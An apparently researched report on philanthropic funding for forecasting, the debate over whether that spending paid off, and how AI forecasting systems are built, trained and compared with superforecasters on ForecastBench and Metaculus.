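The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, has a standing interest in automating research and forecasting. It argues that human forecasters can't keep up with every important technology and how they interact, whereas AI forecasters could update their estimates continuously. It asks for systems that produce and compare forecasts on subjects such as AI capabilities, regulation and biosecurity, and present them in a form people can act on. It has funded an open-source forecasting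 bot at Metaculus that other developers could build on.

Foresight Institute's latest call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, had a deadline of October 31, 2026. Successful applicants could get money, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, with priority for people who would work there in person. The institute says it is worried that computing power, talent and decisions about AI are becoming too concentrated. Much the same worry led Buterin to add decentralisation to defensive acceleration.

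Several small funders shared the cost of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which started in 2019. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Foresight Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving also contributed. QURI maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which each cell can hold a range instead of a single number, and created Squiggle, a programming language for such estimates. It also built an AI program that writes Squiggle models. Coefficient Giving cited this program in its call as an example of what it wanted.

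In 2026 QURI stopped developing new software. Its founder, who had been the main person working there for most of the past year, left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and nobody replaced them full-time. The founder had found QURI's computing budget too small and worried that little time was left before very powerful AI. Guesstimate and Squiggle will stay online because they cost little to run and QURI has enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep.

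The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 as well. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each, mostly to people trying something new. Forecasting was a small part of this. EA Funds, the charity that hosted it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which mainly supports AI safety and governance and lists forecasting among the fields that help with them. The old fund's managers kept control of up to three-quarters of its remaining balance, and the rest goes towards the new fund's first grants.

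The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million, and typical grants will be below $150,000. If every grant were close to that size, the money would pay for six or seven projects across all of the fund's subjects, so it can't replace an $8–10 million call for forecasting and reasoning tools. But the fund's managers expect much more money to arrive. They cite an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people who have become rich from AI could intend to give away another $37–100 billion a year. If so, there will be too few organisations able to use the money. The managers want to help create those organisations now with small, quick grants, most of which they expect to achieve little.

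Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has funded forecasting habits rather than tools. In a comment on Abramovitch's post, one of its staff described a recent large grant that started a forecasting practice at a think tank working on international security. Almost everyone the staff member interviewed beforehand thought of good forecasts as a by-product. They valued the work that goes into a forecast, such as writing a precise question and finding out exactly where colleagues disagree. If they are right, an AI forecaster that returns a probability in two minutes could leave out the useful part of forecasting.

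### Ought and Elicit

The best-known AI tool funded by this kind of philanthropy is Elicit, which began at Ought, a non-profit research lab founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller and funded partly by Open Philanthropy. Ought studied whether people could answer hard questions by breaking them into small pieces, so that different people, and eventually AI systems, could each solve a piece without seeing the whole. It released Elicit in 2020, at first as a tool for turning someone's beliefs into a probability distribution. Forecasters used it to compare their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive.

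As language models improved, Ought turned Elicit into a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts their findings. In 2023 Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Investors put in $9 million, then another $22 million in 2025.

Donors can fairly count this as a success. They paid for several years of exploration with no obvious customer, and it led to a product that researchers use. But investors backed the research assistant, which universities and drug companies will pay for, and not the forecasting tool. A charity that hopes companies will take over its projects should expect those companies to change them.

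In 2024, Lifland put AI products for forecasting and reasoning at the top of a list of forecasting grants he would be excited about, with Elicit and FutureSearch in mind. Alexander names two AI forecasting companies that Open Philanthropy supported, FutureSearch and Mantic, among the start-ups whose systems now match the best humans. This is little reason to credit the grants, since FutureSearch's $356,000 was for writing questions rather than answering them.

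### Adding up the money

These are the main programmes:

| Funder and programme | Dates | Amount | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), forecasting grants | 2015 to March 2026 | More than $26 million by spring 2024, then at least $10 million more | Platforms, research, tournaments and a few AI tools | Fund closed; some grants continue through other funds |
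| Coefficient Giving, call for AI tools | Applications until February 6, 2026 | $8–10 million planned | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning | Fewer grants expected than planned; no public list found |
| Future of Life Foundation, fellowship | July to October 2025 | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | Prototypes of tools for reasoning and coordination | Several projects continue; more fellowships undecided |
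| Foresight Institute, AI grants | Latest deadline October 31, 2026 | Grants, office space and computing power | Automated research and forecasting, among other subjects | Past grants include an open-source bot at Metaculus |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 to 2026 | Just under $35 million, mostly for other subjects | Small, early projects, including QURI | Closed |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | From 2026 | About $1 million to start | AI safety and governance, with forecasting in support | First report due by the end of 2026 |

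The highest estimate of the total comes from Abramovitch, who thinks people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. This figure calls for some caution because Abramovitch's post said that the Swift Centre, a group that makes forecasts for organisations, had received millions in funding. Someone from the Swift Centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. Abramovitch, who had worked from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, agreed to correct the post.

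The Open Philanthropy grants described in this section, together with a few smaller ones to the same recipients, total about $36 million. The Forecasting Research Institute received about half, $18.2 million. Metaculus got $8.4 million, the Maryland laboratory $8 million, Sage $1.1 million and FutureSearch less than $0.4 million. The total is a minimum because it leaves out grants of unknown size, such as Mantic's.

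Open Philanthropy's count agrees fairly well. In spring 2024 it reported 22 forecasting grants worth more than $26 million. A commenter on Abramovitch's post put the fund's grants for 2025 at $15.9 million, which is plausible given that the Forecasting Research Institute alone was awarded $10 million that year. These total about $42 million, excluding the later months of 2024 and anything from 2026. The total could reach $100 million only if other donors gave more than Open Philanthropy did, or if it included investments in companies such as the prediction market Manifold. Abramovitch does count such investments.

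The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Another commenter guessed that perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future went to forecasting, but only by counting AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Few people would call METR a forecasting project, though forecasters rely heavily on its measurements.

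Under any of these definitions, very little of the traceable money was for AI forecasters. Only FutureSearch's grant and the $100,000 benchmark had automated forecasting as their stated purpose, and together they make up 1.3% of the $36 million. The true share is higher, because general grants to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute also paid for some AI work, but the call for proposals would still have been a big increase, at roughly twenty times those two grants combined. The Forecasting Fund's results are therefore mostly evidence about what happens when philanthropists pay for human forecasting. The disappointments may well carry over to AI tools where the problem was that nobody used the forecasts, but less so where good forecasts were slow and expensive to make.

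## The case for ending charitable spending on forecasting

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, published in April 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued that forecasting isn't useful enough to deserve charitable money. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and has won a five-figure sum on Polymarket, which uses real money. He points out that he would gain status if everyone thought forecasting was useful.

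### The argument

Abramovitch thinks that supporters of forecasting should choose a problem and then look for whatever solves it, instead of asking how forecasting could improve decisions. He compares them to cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who believe in a technology and then look for ways to use it.

He also posted *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the discussion site LessWrong. One reader replied that a half-developed tool can save years when a suitable problem turns up, and gave the example of using blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, to record where minerals come from. Another reader objected that the main problem with mineral records is people entering false data, which a blockchain doesn't prevent. The first reader admitted that there were probably better examples.

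Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and thinks this should have produced visible results by now. Outsiders can trace less than half that much in grants, but $40 million should have produced visible results too. He also counts thousands of person-years spent on forecasting. He takes the large share of money that went to platforms and software as a sign that forecasts aren't very valuable. If they were, he would expect funders to spend most of it on teams of forecasters or on subsidies for markets on important questions.

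Abramovitch accepts that some early forecasting grants may have made sense as "hits-based giving", in which funders back many unlikely projects and expect a few huge successes to make up for the failures. But a funder who reasons this way has to look for the huge success and stop funding forecasting if it doesn't come.

Abramovitch thinks the funding continued because forecasting had become part of the culture. He sees it as a game that suits people in effective altruism very well, because they get to be right when others are wrong. He likes board games but doesn't claim that they do any good, whereas someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% can feel that they have improved the world's knowledge.

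A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, the 2024 announcement, had similarly complained that thousands of people knew forecasting mainly from competitions designed for their enjoyment, which had little to do with informing decision-makers. Another commenter replied that the community's interest in forecasting was much older than these competitions. Either way, people's enjoyment of forecasting doesn't show that it is useless. It could explain why funders kept paying for forecasting if it was useless, so the argument depends on whether forecasting has really failed to produce results.

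### What counts as a result

Abramovitch contrasts forecasting with causes that have demonstrable results. Campaigners have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation has saved about 200,000 lives. On AI, he cites laws that have "passed or almost passed". On LessWrong, he also put the cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000, and the cost of keeping a chicken out of a cage for ten years at about $1. At that rate, $100 million would save 20,000 children. By his figures, the investment in Manifold comes to about $6,000 per daily user.

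Not all of these examples meet the same standard. People can count hens and estimate malaria deaths with and without bed nets, but a law that almost passed hasn't protected anyone. If near misses in AI policy count as tangible, so should some of forecasting's indirect effects, such as the request for better AI tests that a forecasting tournament partly inspired. One commenter noticed that the list contains no technical advances in AI safety, so a funder who applied the standard consistently might have to stop funding technical safety research too.

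Another difficulty is that better information usually helps somebody else's project, where its contribution is easy to overlook or exaggerate. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread argued that research forecasting how hard it would be to grow meat without animals had plausibly led donors to put millions of dollars to better use, because there were good alternatives such as cage-free campaigns. If so, forecasting deserves a little of the credit for helping hens, one of Abramovitch's own examples. Another commenter wasn't sure that the research had moved opinion in the right direction.

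The commenter who raised the meat research also objected to the comparison with malaria, saying that most donors who fund forecasting would otherwise fund other work on AI or the long-term future, not bed nets. The commenter said that to persuade these donors, Abramovitch would have to argue against long-term giving in general, including the view that future generations matter enormously because there could be so many of them.

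That is a good objection to the price of $5,000 per life, but forecasting still competes with other AI projects for funding. The forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in 2024 that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants seemed much less valuable than its AI safety grants. Lifland shares the long-term outlook, so donors can't dismiss his judgment as a difference in values.

Some defenders of forecasting instead cited large estimated benefits. One estimated that making war between countries 0.1% less likely would be worth about $1 billion a year, and thought forecasting probably achieved this. Nobody can check whether forecasting has this effect, and almost any charity that works on international relations could claim the same.

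Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, gave a more specific answer. Asked for a decision that markets on nuclear war had changed, he said they had helped set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue, and the number of emergency bags to keep there. Abramovitch found this interesting but didn't change his mind. Another reader warned that such markets probably understate the danger, because traders gain little from winning a bet on the end of the world.

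### Forecasting as measurement

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, began his reply by declaring his interest. He thinks the fair comparison is with organisations that publish measurements, such as Epoch and the statistics website Our World in Data, or with think tanks that work on AI policy. Their benefits are spread across many readers, and he has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate them. Governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy. If forecasts change people's views on it, he argues, it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that sum on improving them.

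Abramovitch answered that measuring such benefits is hard but not impossible. Our World in Data can count its readers and citations, and the institute could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its research made the change. Rosenberg had said that many of the details were confidential, so Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He also warned Rosenberg that people tend to overrate work their jobs depend on. Abramovitch has commitments of his own, since he works at the AI company Mechanize and makes grants for animal welfare, the cause his hen example comes from.

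Open Philanthropy gave the institute about $18.2 million. By his method, the institute's research would have to raise the chance of a $364 million improvement by five percentage points to be worth that much, or do the equivalent through several smaller decisions. That isn't absurd when governments are deciding how to regulate AI. But it would only break even, and a funder wants to do better than its next-best grant. Comparing forecasters with think tanks is fairer than comparing them with bed nets, but it gives no reason to fund forecasters over think tanks.

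Rosenberg concedes a good deal. The impact of forecasting research has fallen far short of what he had dreamed of, and he is unsure whether it will have enough in future. He lists several faults:

- Typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how fast AI models would improve on standard tests. It is useful to know this, but it would help more to know whom to trust.
- Forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research that explains the arguments, and on many topics nobody has done that research.
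- Few of the experts in the institute's studies expect AI to transform the world soon, so the studies can't properly compare that view with the more gradual one.

The first fault is the most damaging, because these funders want forecasts about AI most. A LessWrong commenter complained that superforecasters had been much further off than some individual AI researchers about whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another commenter suspected that the superforecasters had relied on comparisons with the wrong past events, and the first commenter had no better explanation.

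### Four kinds of spending

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "forecasting" for very different grants. The Founders Pledge staff member who commented on the post separated four kinds: research on making forecasts more accurate, platforms and other efforts to popularize forecasting, forecasting practices inside influential institutions, and support for groups whose forecasts many people use.

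The staff member thinks more research into making forecasts slightly more accurate is probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. That seems right for most questions, but not for rare disasters.

But researchers have also learned how to get good forecasts cheaply. Abramovitch suggested just asking three smart people. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform where social scientists predict the results of studies, replied that this is forecasting too, and that research shows how to do it better. In Vivalt's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and small adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60%, leaving about 16% of the original. Even five forecasts gave much of the benefit of averaging. Vivalt uses such forecasts to work out how many participants an experiment needs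 to detect an effect.

Abramovitch's argument is stronger for platforms and tournaments. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* had already examined a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy and Metaculus ran, perhaps the best-funded of its kind. Each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, and most questions in one round had few or no comments. The post's best guess was that the forecasts would have no impact.

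The main defence of forecasting platforms is *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately* (2026), by the LessWrong user Ben. Ben thinks the money that started Metaculus and Manifold was extremely well spent, because tens of thousands of people now get information from them every day. Ben compares the sites to Wikipedia, which was a better use of money than hiring encyclopedia writers would have been. But Ben agrees that tens of millions of dollars more would probably not bring a great return, so the two posts differ mostly over past spending.

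Ben also credits forecasting research with helping Polymarket and its rival Kalshi grow. Abramovitch replies that both companies are good businesses that mainly provide sports gambling. If the research did help them, donors may bear some responsibility for the gambling losses. The grants would then have been harmful, whereas Abramovitch's complaint is that they were useless.

Others argued that funders had spent too little on getting institutions to use forecasts. Abramovitch is wary of this argument because start-ups that blame poor sales on their marketing usually have a poor product. Chatbots, by contrast, spread quickly with little advertising. A LessWrong reader countered that seat belts and childproof medicine caps were useful from the beginning, but it took long campaigns to get people to use them. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against forecasting, though it is still some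 evidence after this much effort.

Forecasting may also help employers find talented people. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* listed large tournaments as a way to train and vet them, and defenders of forecasting pointed to Joel Becker, a former top trader on Manifold who went on to run well-known studies at METR. Abramovitch suspects such people would have done well anyway. He guesses that only five to ten previously unknown people owe their jobs to their forecasting. If that were the only benefit of $100 million in spending, each of those jobs would have cost at least $10 million.

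### What carries over to AI tools

Abramovitch says little about AI forecasters. When Rosenberg suggested that they would transform the field, Abramovitch replied that people could say the same about AI in almost every field. He told another defender that if AI systems want forecasts they will make their own, so people can relax for now. But the case for funding these tools early is that their forecasts may otherwise come too late, and the record of human forecasting doesn't show whether that will happen.

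That record is also a poor guide to what happens when answers are cheap. If ten people earning $50 an hour each spend three hours on a question, the answer costs $1,500. If an AI forecaster's answer costs $5, the same money buys 300 answers, each within minutes.

This matters most for narrow questions. A LessWrong commenter argued that forecasting sites favour questions that are fun to bet on but hard to act on, such as whether human-level AI will arrive by 2027. An AI company may need to know whether a safety test will soon be too easy for its models. Few volunteers would bother with that question, and those who did would lack the company's internal data. Rosenberg expects that users of AI forecasters will be able to upload confidential documents and get a detailed explanation with every forecast. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, written by FutureSearch staff, argues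 that readers of human forecasts often get numbers without a picture of how the world works, which these explanations could provide.

However, high costs can't explain why decision-makers ignored the forecasts that Metaculus and Manifold have published for free for years. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a LessWrong post by someone whose job is to think about the future for decision-makers, therefore predicts that faster and more accurate AI forecasts will make little difference by themselves. The hard part is working out what matters, and a forecaster usually starts after someone else has done that.

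The post's example is the bidding war for the media company Warner. Gamblers could bet on who would win, but a shareholder such as the investment firm BlackRock needed to know how the deal would affect the share price and the rest of the industry. An AI forecaster could estimate those effects too, but only if somebody at BlackRock asked for the estimate.

Abramovitch's demand that people start with a problem also applies to AI tools, and funders can use it to test each grant. For example, a hospital group that wants to know every week which drugs may run short has a problem to solve, while a developer who plans to build a more accurate forecaster and find users later does not. Greater accuracy is worth even less to most users once AI forecasters match the best humans.

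The complaint about enjoyment mostly doesn't apply to AI forecasting, because software doesn't take up volunteers' time, though people also enjoy building bots and competing on leaderboards. The defence that tournaments reveal talented people is also weaker, because they will no longer reveal many if software does the forecasting.

The rule about stopping failed bets applies fully to AI tools. Abramovitch asked Rosenberg when, if ever, it would be reasonable to give up on forecasting. A funder of AI tools could decide this in advance, for example by ending its support if no institution is still using a tool after two years. But it shouldn't reject new spending just because earlier spending did poorly. One LessWrong reader imagined $100 million of grants that had produced only $10 million of value. Another $10 million would still be worth spending if it raised the total value to $30 million.

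## How AI forecasting systems work and how accurate they are

How much a funder should pay for better AI forecasts depends on how good current ones are. By late 2026, the best systems did about as well as top human forecasters on questions with clear answers a few months away. Most of these systems are general language models inside a scaffold, though some developers now train models specifically to forecast.

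### One question, step by step

For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end colds and other respiratory infections, and he wanted to know its chances of success. Forecasters need precise questions, so he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040.

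After two minutes the program had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are separate runs of the AI that each work on part of the problem. It was looking into whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes. The forecast took five minutes and cost Alexander $8. It gave a probability of 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources.

The explanation listed obstacles that would all have to be overcome. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of research have not produced a vaccine. By the project's own estimate, it won't sell anything for at least five to seven years. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. And because the US doesn't routinely count colds, it might be hard to show that they had fallen by half even if they had.

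A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can score them for accuracy until 2040.

More is public about the inside of a system from Cassi, another forecasting company. The Forecasting Research Institute outlined it in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from July 2026. Given the question about colds, it would work roughly like this:

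1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, such as whether any cold vaccine is in late trials, and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves up-to-date material.
3. It filters the material for relevance and recency. A ten-year-old article about the prospects for a vaccine would probably go.
4. Several AI models read what is left, and each makes a forecast.
5. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

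Research seems to matter a lot to a bot's accuracy. *FutureEval*, Metaculus's summary of its tournaments for forecasting bots, reports that winners used about 1.7 different research sources on average, against 1.0 for the rest. Bots that use what they have found to decide what to search for next tend to beat those that search once. Which search company they use makes no clear difference.

The forecasting step can be simple. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces the roughly thirty-line prompt for its own basic bots. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot runs the prompt five times and combines the answers.

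To forecast whether something will happen by a certain date, Mantic's system uses a model that describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and estimates when the event would be likely to happen in each, rather than stating a probability directly. For example, if the question is whether one country will attack another this year, the model might give a 30% weight to a worsening crisis, in which an attack has a 60% chance of coming before the deadline, and a 70% weight to a continuing stand-off, in which the chance is 5%. The forecast is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or 21.5%.

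Combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters make different mistakes. In Mantic's tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, because it was accurate and disagreed with the others more often. The AIA Forecaster, built in 2025 by the AI lab of the hedge fund Bridgewater, has a supervising agent that tries to reconcile such disagreements, according to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*.

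The last step is to adjust the forecasts. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and Bridgewater's system corrects for this statistically. For example, if events that a system gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time, a program can change its 70% forecasts to 80%. Most winners of the Metaculus bot tournaments make some correction of this kind and also set a minimum and maximum probability. But bot makers disagree about how much it helps to push forecasts away from 50%.

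Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander put the lead at about six months in November 2026. Either figure would support Finnveden's warning that better models soon overtake scaffolds. Yet the simple Metaculus bots have been falling in the rankings. Their best one came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that newer models make better use of scaffolds. But the bots probably also fell partly because competitors could switch to a newer model during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots the same.

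### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can also train the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model makes several forecasts on a question whose answer the developers know, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to reason the way it did in the better forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions from a prediction market, and it matched the accuracy of much larger models.

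Mantic did something similar with Thinking Machines Lab, which offers a model-training service, and described the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post on the lab's site. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", with the Brier score as the reward. It then tested the model on Metaculus questions, using a scale on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 0. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models of the time.

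The model gained only about 3 points, instead of 7, when Mantic trained it without the research and scenario tools, so training didn't make the scaffold unnecessary. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, which falls within the period the training questions covered, August 2024 to December 2025. The model never trained on the test questions, but it could have learned a little about that quarter from the others, which slightly weakens the result.

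#### Finding enough questions

Waiting for events to happen would make training much too slow. A model also learns little from each yes-or-no question, because it can get half of such questions right with bad reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) therefore turns past news into questions with many possible answers, such as whom Ukraine would confirm as its new prime minister on July 17, 2025. One model writes the questions from news articles, and another filters and rewrites them.

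*Curating the Future*, a conference paper on this method, reports that training on the raw questions made models worse, while training on carefully selected questions made them better.

Mantic faced the same shortage. In *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), a second guest post for Thinking Machines Lab from November 24, Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that had resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi that year. Removing duplicates left 304,000, removing questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600, and removing trivial questions, such as how many views a video would get, left 3,900. Mantic therefore had AI models write 45,000 questions from the news. One asked how many ships Japan's foreign ministry would report as still in the Persian Gulf at the end of June 2026. Training on the AI-written questions also improved the model's scores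 on real questions from the three sites.

#### Keeping the future out

Past-casting fails if the model can find out what happened. This problem, called leakage, can arise in several places:

- The model may remember the event, so developers use events from after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.
- A search may return an article from after the event. Mantic's tools return only what was available on the date of the question. It keeps its own copy of every past version of Wikipedia, for instance, because Wikipedia's public search covers only current articles.
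- The wording of a question may give something away. The example about Ukraine shows how hard this is to prevent, since it tells the model that a new prime minister will be confirmed on a particular day.

Dated sources also have to return results quickly, because the model trains on thousands of questions at once. Mantic estimates that its latest training run would have taken about nine years if the model had relied on outside services at their usual speed limits.

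#### Rewarding good forecasts that turn out badly

Real outcomes are a noisy training signal because they depend partly on luck. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% scores worse on average than a forecast of 70%, but it scores better whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten. Each question has only one outcome, so training rewards overconfidence on most questions. In Mantic's simulation of a numerical question, an overconfident forecast beat an accurate one 60% of the time, although the accurate one did better overall.

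Mantic's solution was to base part of the reward on the actual outcome and part on forecasts of the same question by an ensemble, a group of leading models. The second part is the score the model being trained would get on average if the ensemble were right. If the ensemble's forecast is 70%, this part is higher for a forecast of 70% than for one of 90%, whatever the outcome. The model may learn the ensemble's mistakes, so real outcomes still have to count.

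The new model does its own research, whereas the one from March worked from material that other agents had gathered. Mantic tested it on 200 numerical questions, all from after its knowledge cutoff of September 15, 2026. It was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. That made it affordable to produce 100,000 forecasts about S&P 500 companies under various what-if scenarios.

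### Parity on ForecastBench

These tests compare models with other models. The usual test for comparing them with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Dataset questions are templates filled in from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and are more often about one-off events.

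Dataset questions suit AI systems because they can quickly look up, for example, how often a share price has risen by 5% in a month. The institute considers market questions a better test of the kind of judgment human forecasters have.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI systems. Their Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably reached parity with superforecasters overall, and that Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions.

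The claim of parity relies on p-values. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time, a p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. But a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

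Few human forecasts were available for comparison. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered different questions later, so ForecastBench measures how much better or worse each forecaster did than the market price. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220.

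This method assumes that the market was as easy to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If prices became more accurate over that time, the comparison is unfair to the AI systems, and if less accurate, to the humans. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an easier mix of questions, and found that this made almost no difference.

The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026.

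### What Good Judgment objects to

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied within weeks in *Not So Fast*. It mainly objected that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with human performance measured once, two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work together and update more often, and teams beat individuals in experiments in the original Good Judgment Project.

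Good Judgment also disliked the questions because some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are about data series. Few resemble what its clients ask about, such as new geopolitical risks with little data.

Its most interesting objection is that systems like GPT-4.5 may be doing little more than repeating market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

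Good Judgment backed this up with a test by the *Financial Times* on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI system only matched the market, and according to its explanation for one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut. The market probability was in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast fell below 90% for a time.

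They were right, but one meeting is weak evidence of better judgment. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 if the cut happens and worsens it by about 0.15 if it doesn't. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much better evidence.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

Dominus studied the copying problem using 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench market questions. Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, did better than it would have by submitting the price it was shown. Reliably worse results came from 442 entries. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will look good by luck.

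The effect of the price is easiest to see in ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no special tools. The benchmark converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. Here are the results for market questions as of August 2026:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models that didn't see the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models that saw the price | 68.1 |
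| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models' forecasts were hardly more accurate than an uninformed guess when the models weren't given the market price. Including the price made their forecasts far more accurate, though still less accurate than the price itself.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market when tested separately, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks testing them separately is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the only human group in question. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for being near the top of the leaderboard, and whichever entry is at the top has probably been lucky.

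The market price is also hard to beat. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. ForecastBench scores forecasters against the price on the day their forecasts are due, but the price it shows them is ten days older. A system with web access could look up the newer price. Copying that price would score 72.3, well below Cassi's system, so copying can't fully explain its result.

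Bridgewater's system was less accurate than actively traded prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. A forecasting system can therefore add information that the market price doesn't reflect, even when it is less accurate overall.

The founder of Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That claim is consistent with Dominus, because a trader can bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question. Alexander also points out that AI systems can check hundreds of small markets a week, which would take a person far too long.

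### Against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids several of the problems with ForecastBench. It picks ten professional forecasters for their record on the site and asks them to answer about a hundred of the questions that the bots answer in the same season. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It selects these bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots it picks.

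For a yes-or-no question, the score is

score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and p is the one that the professionals gave. A negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the averages from each season:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 60% |
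|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | 59.8% |

The last column expresses the score as a typical forecast. In the second quarter of 2025, when the professionals gave a 60% chance to an event that later happened, the bots typically gave it 49%. By summer 2026, the two groups' forecasts were practically the same.

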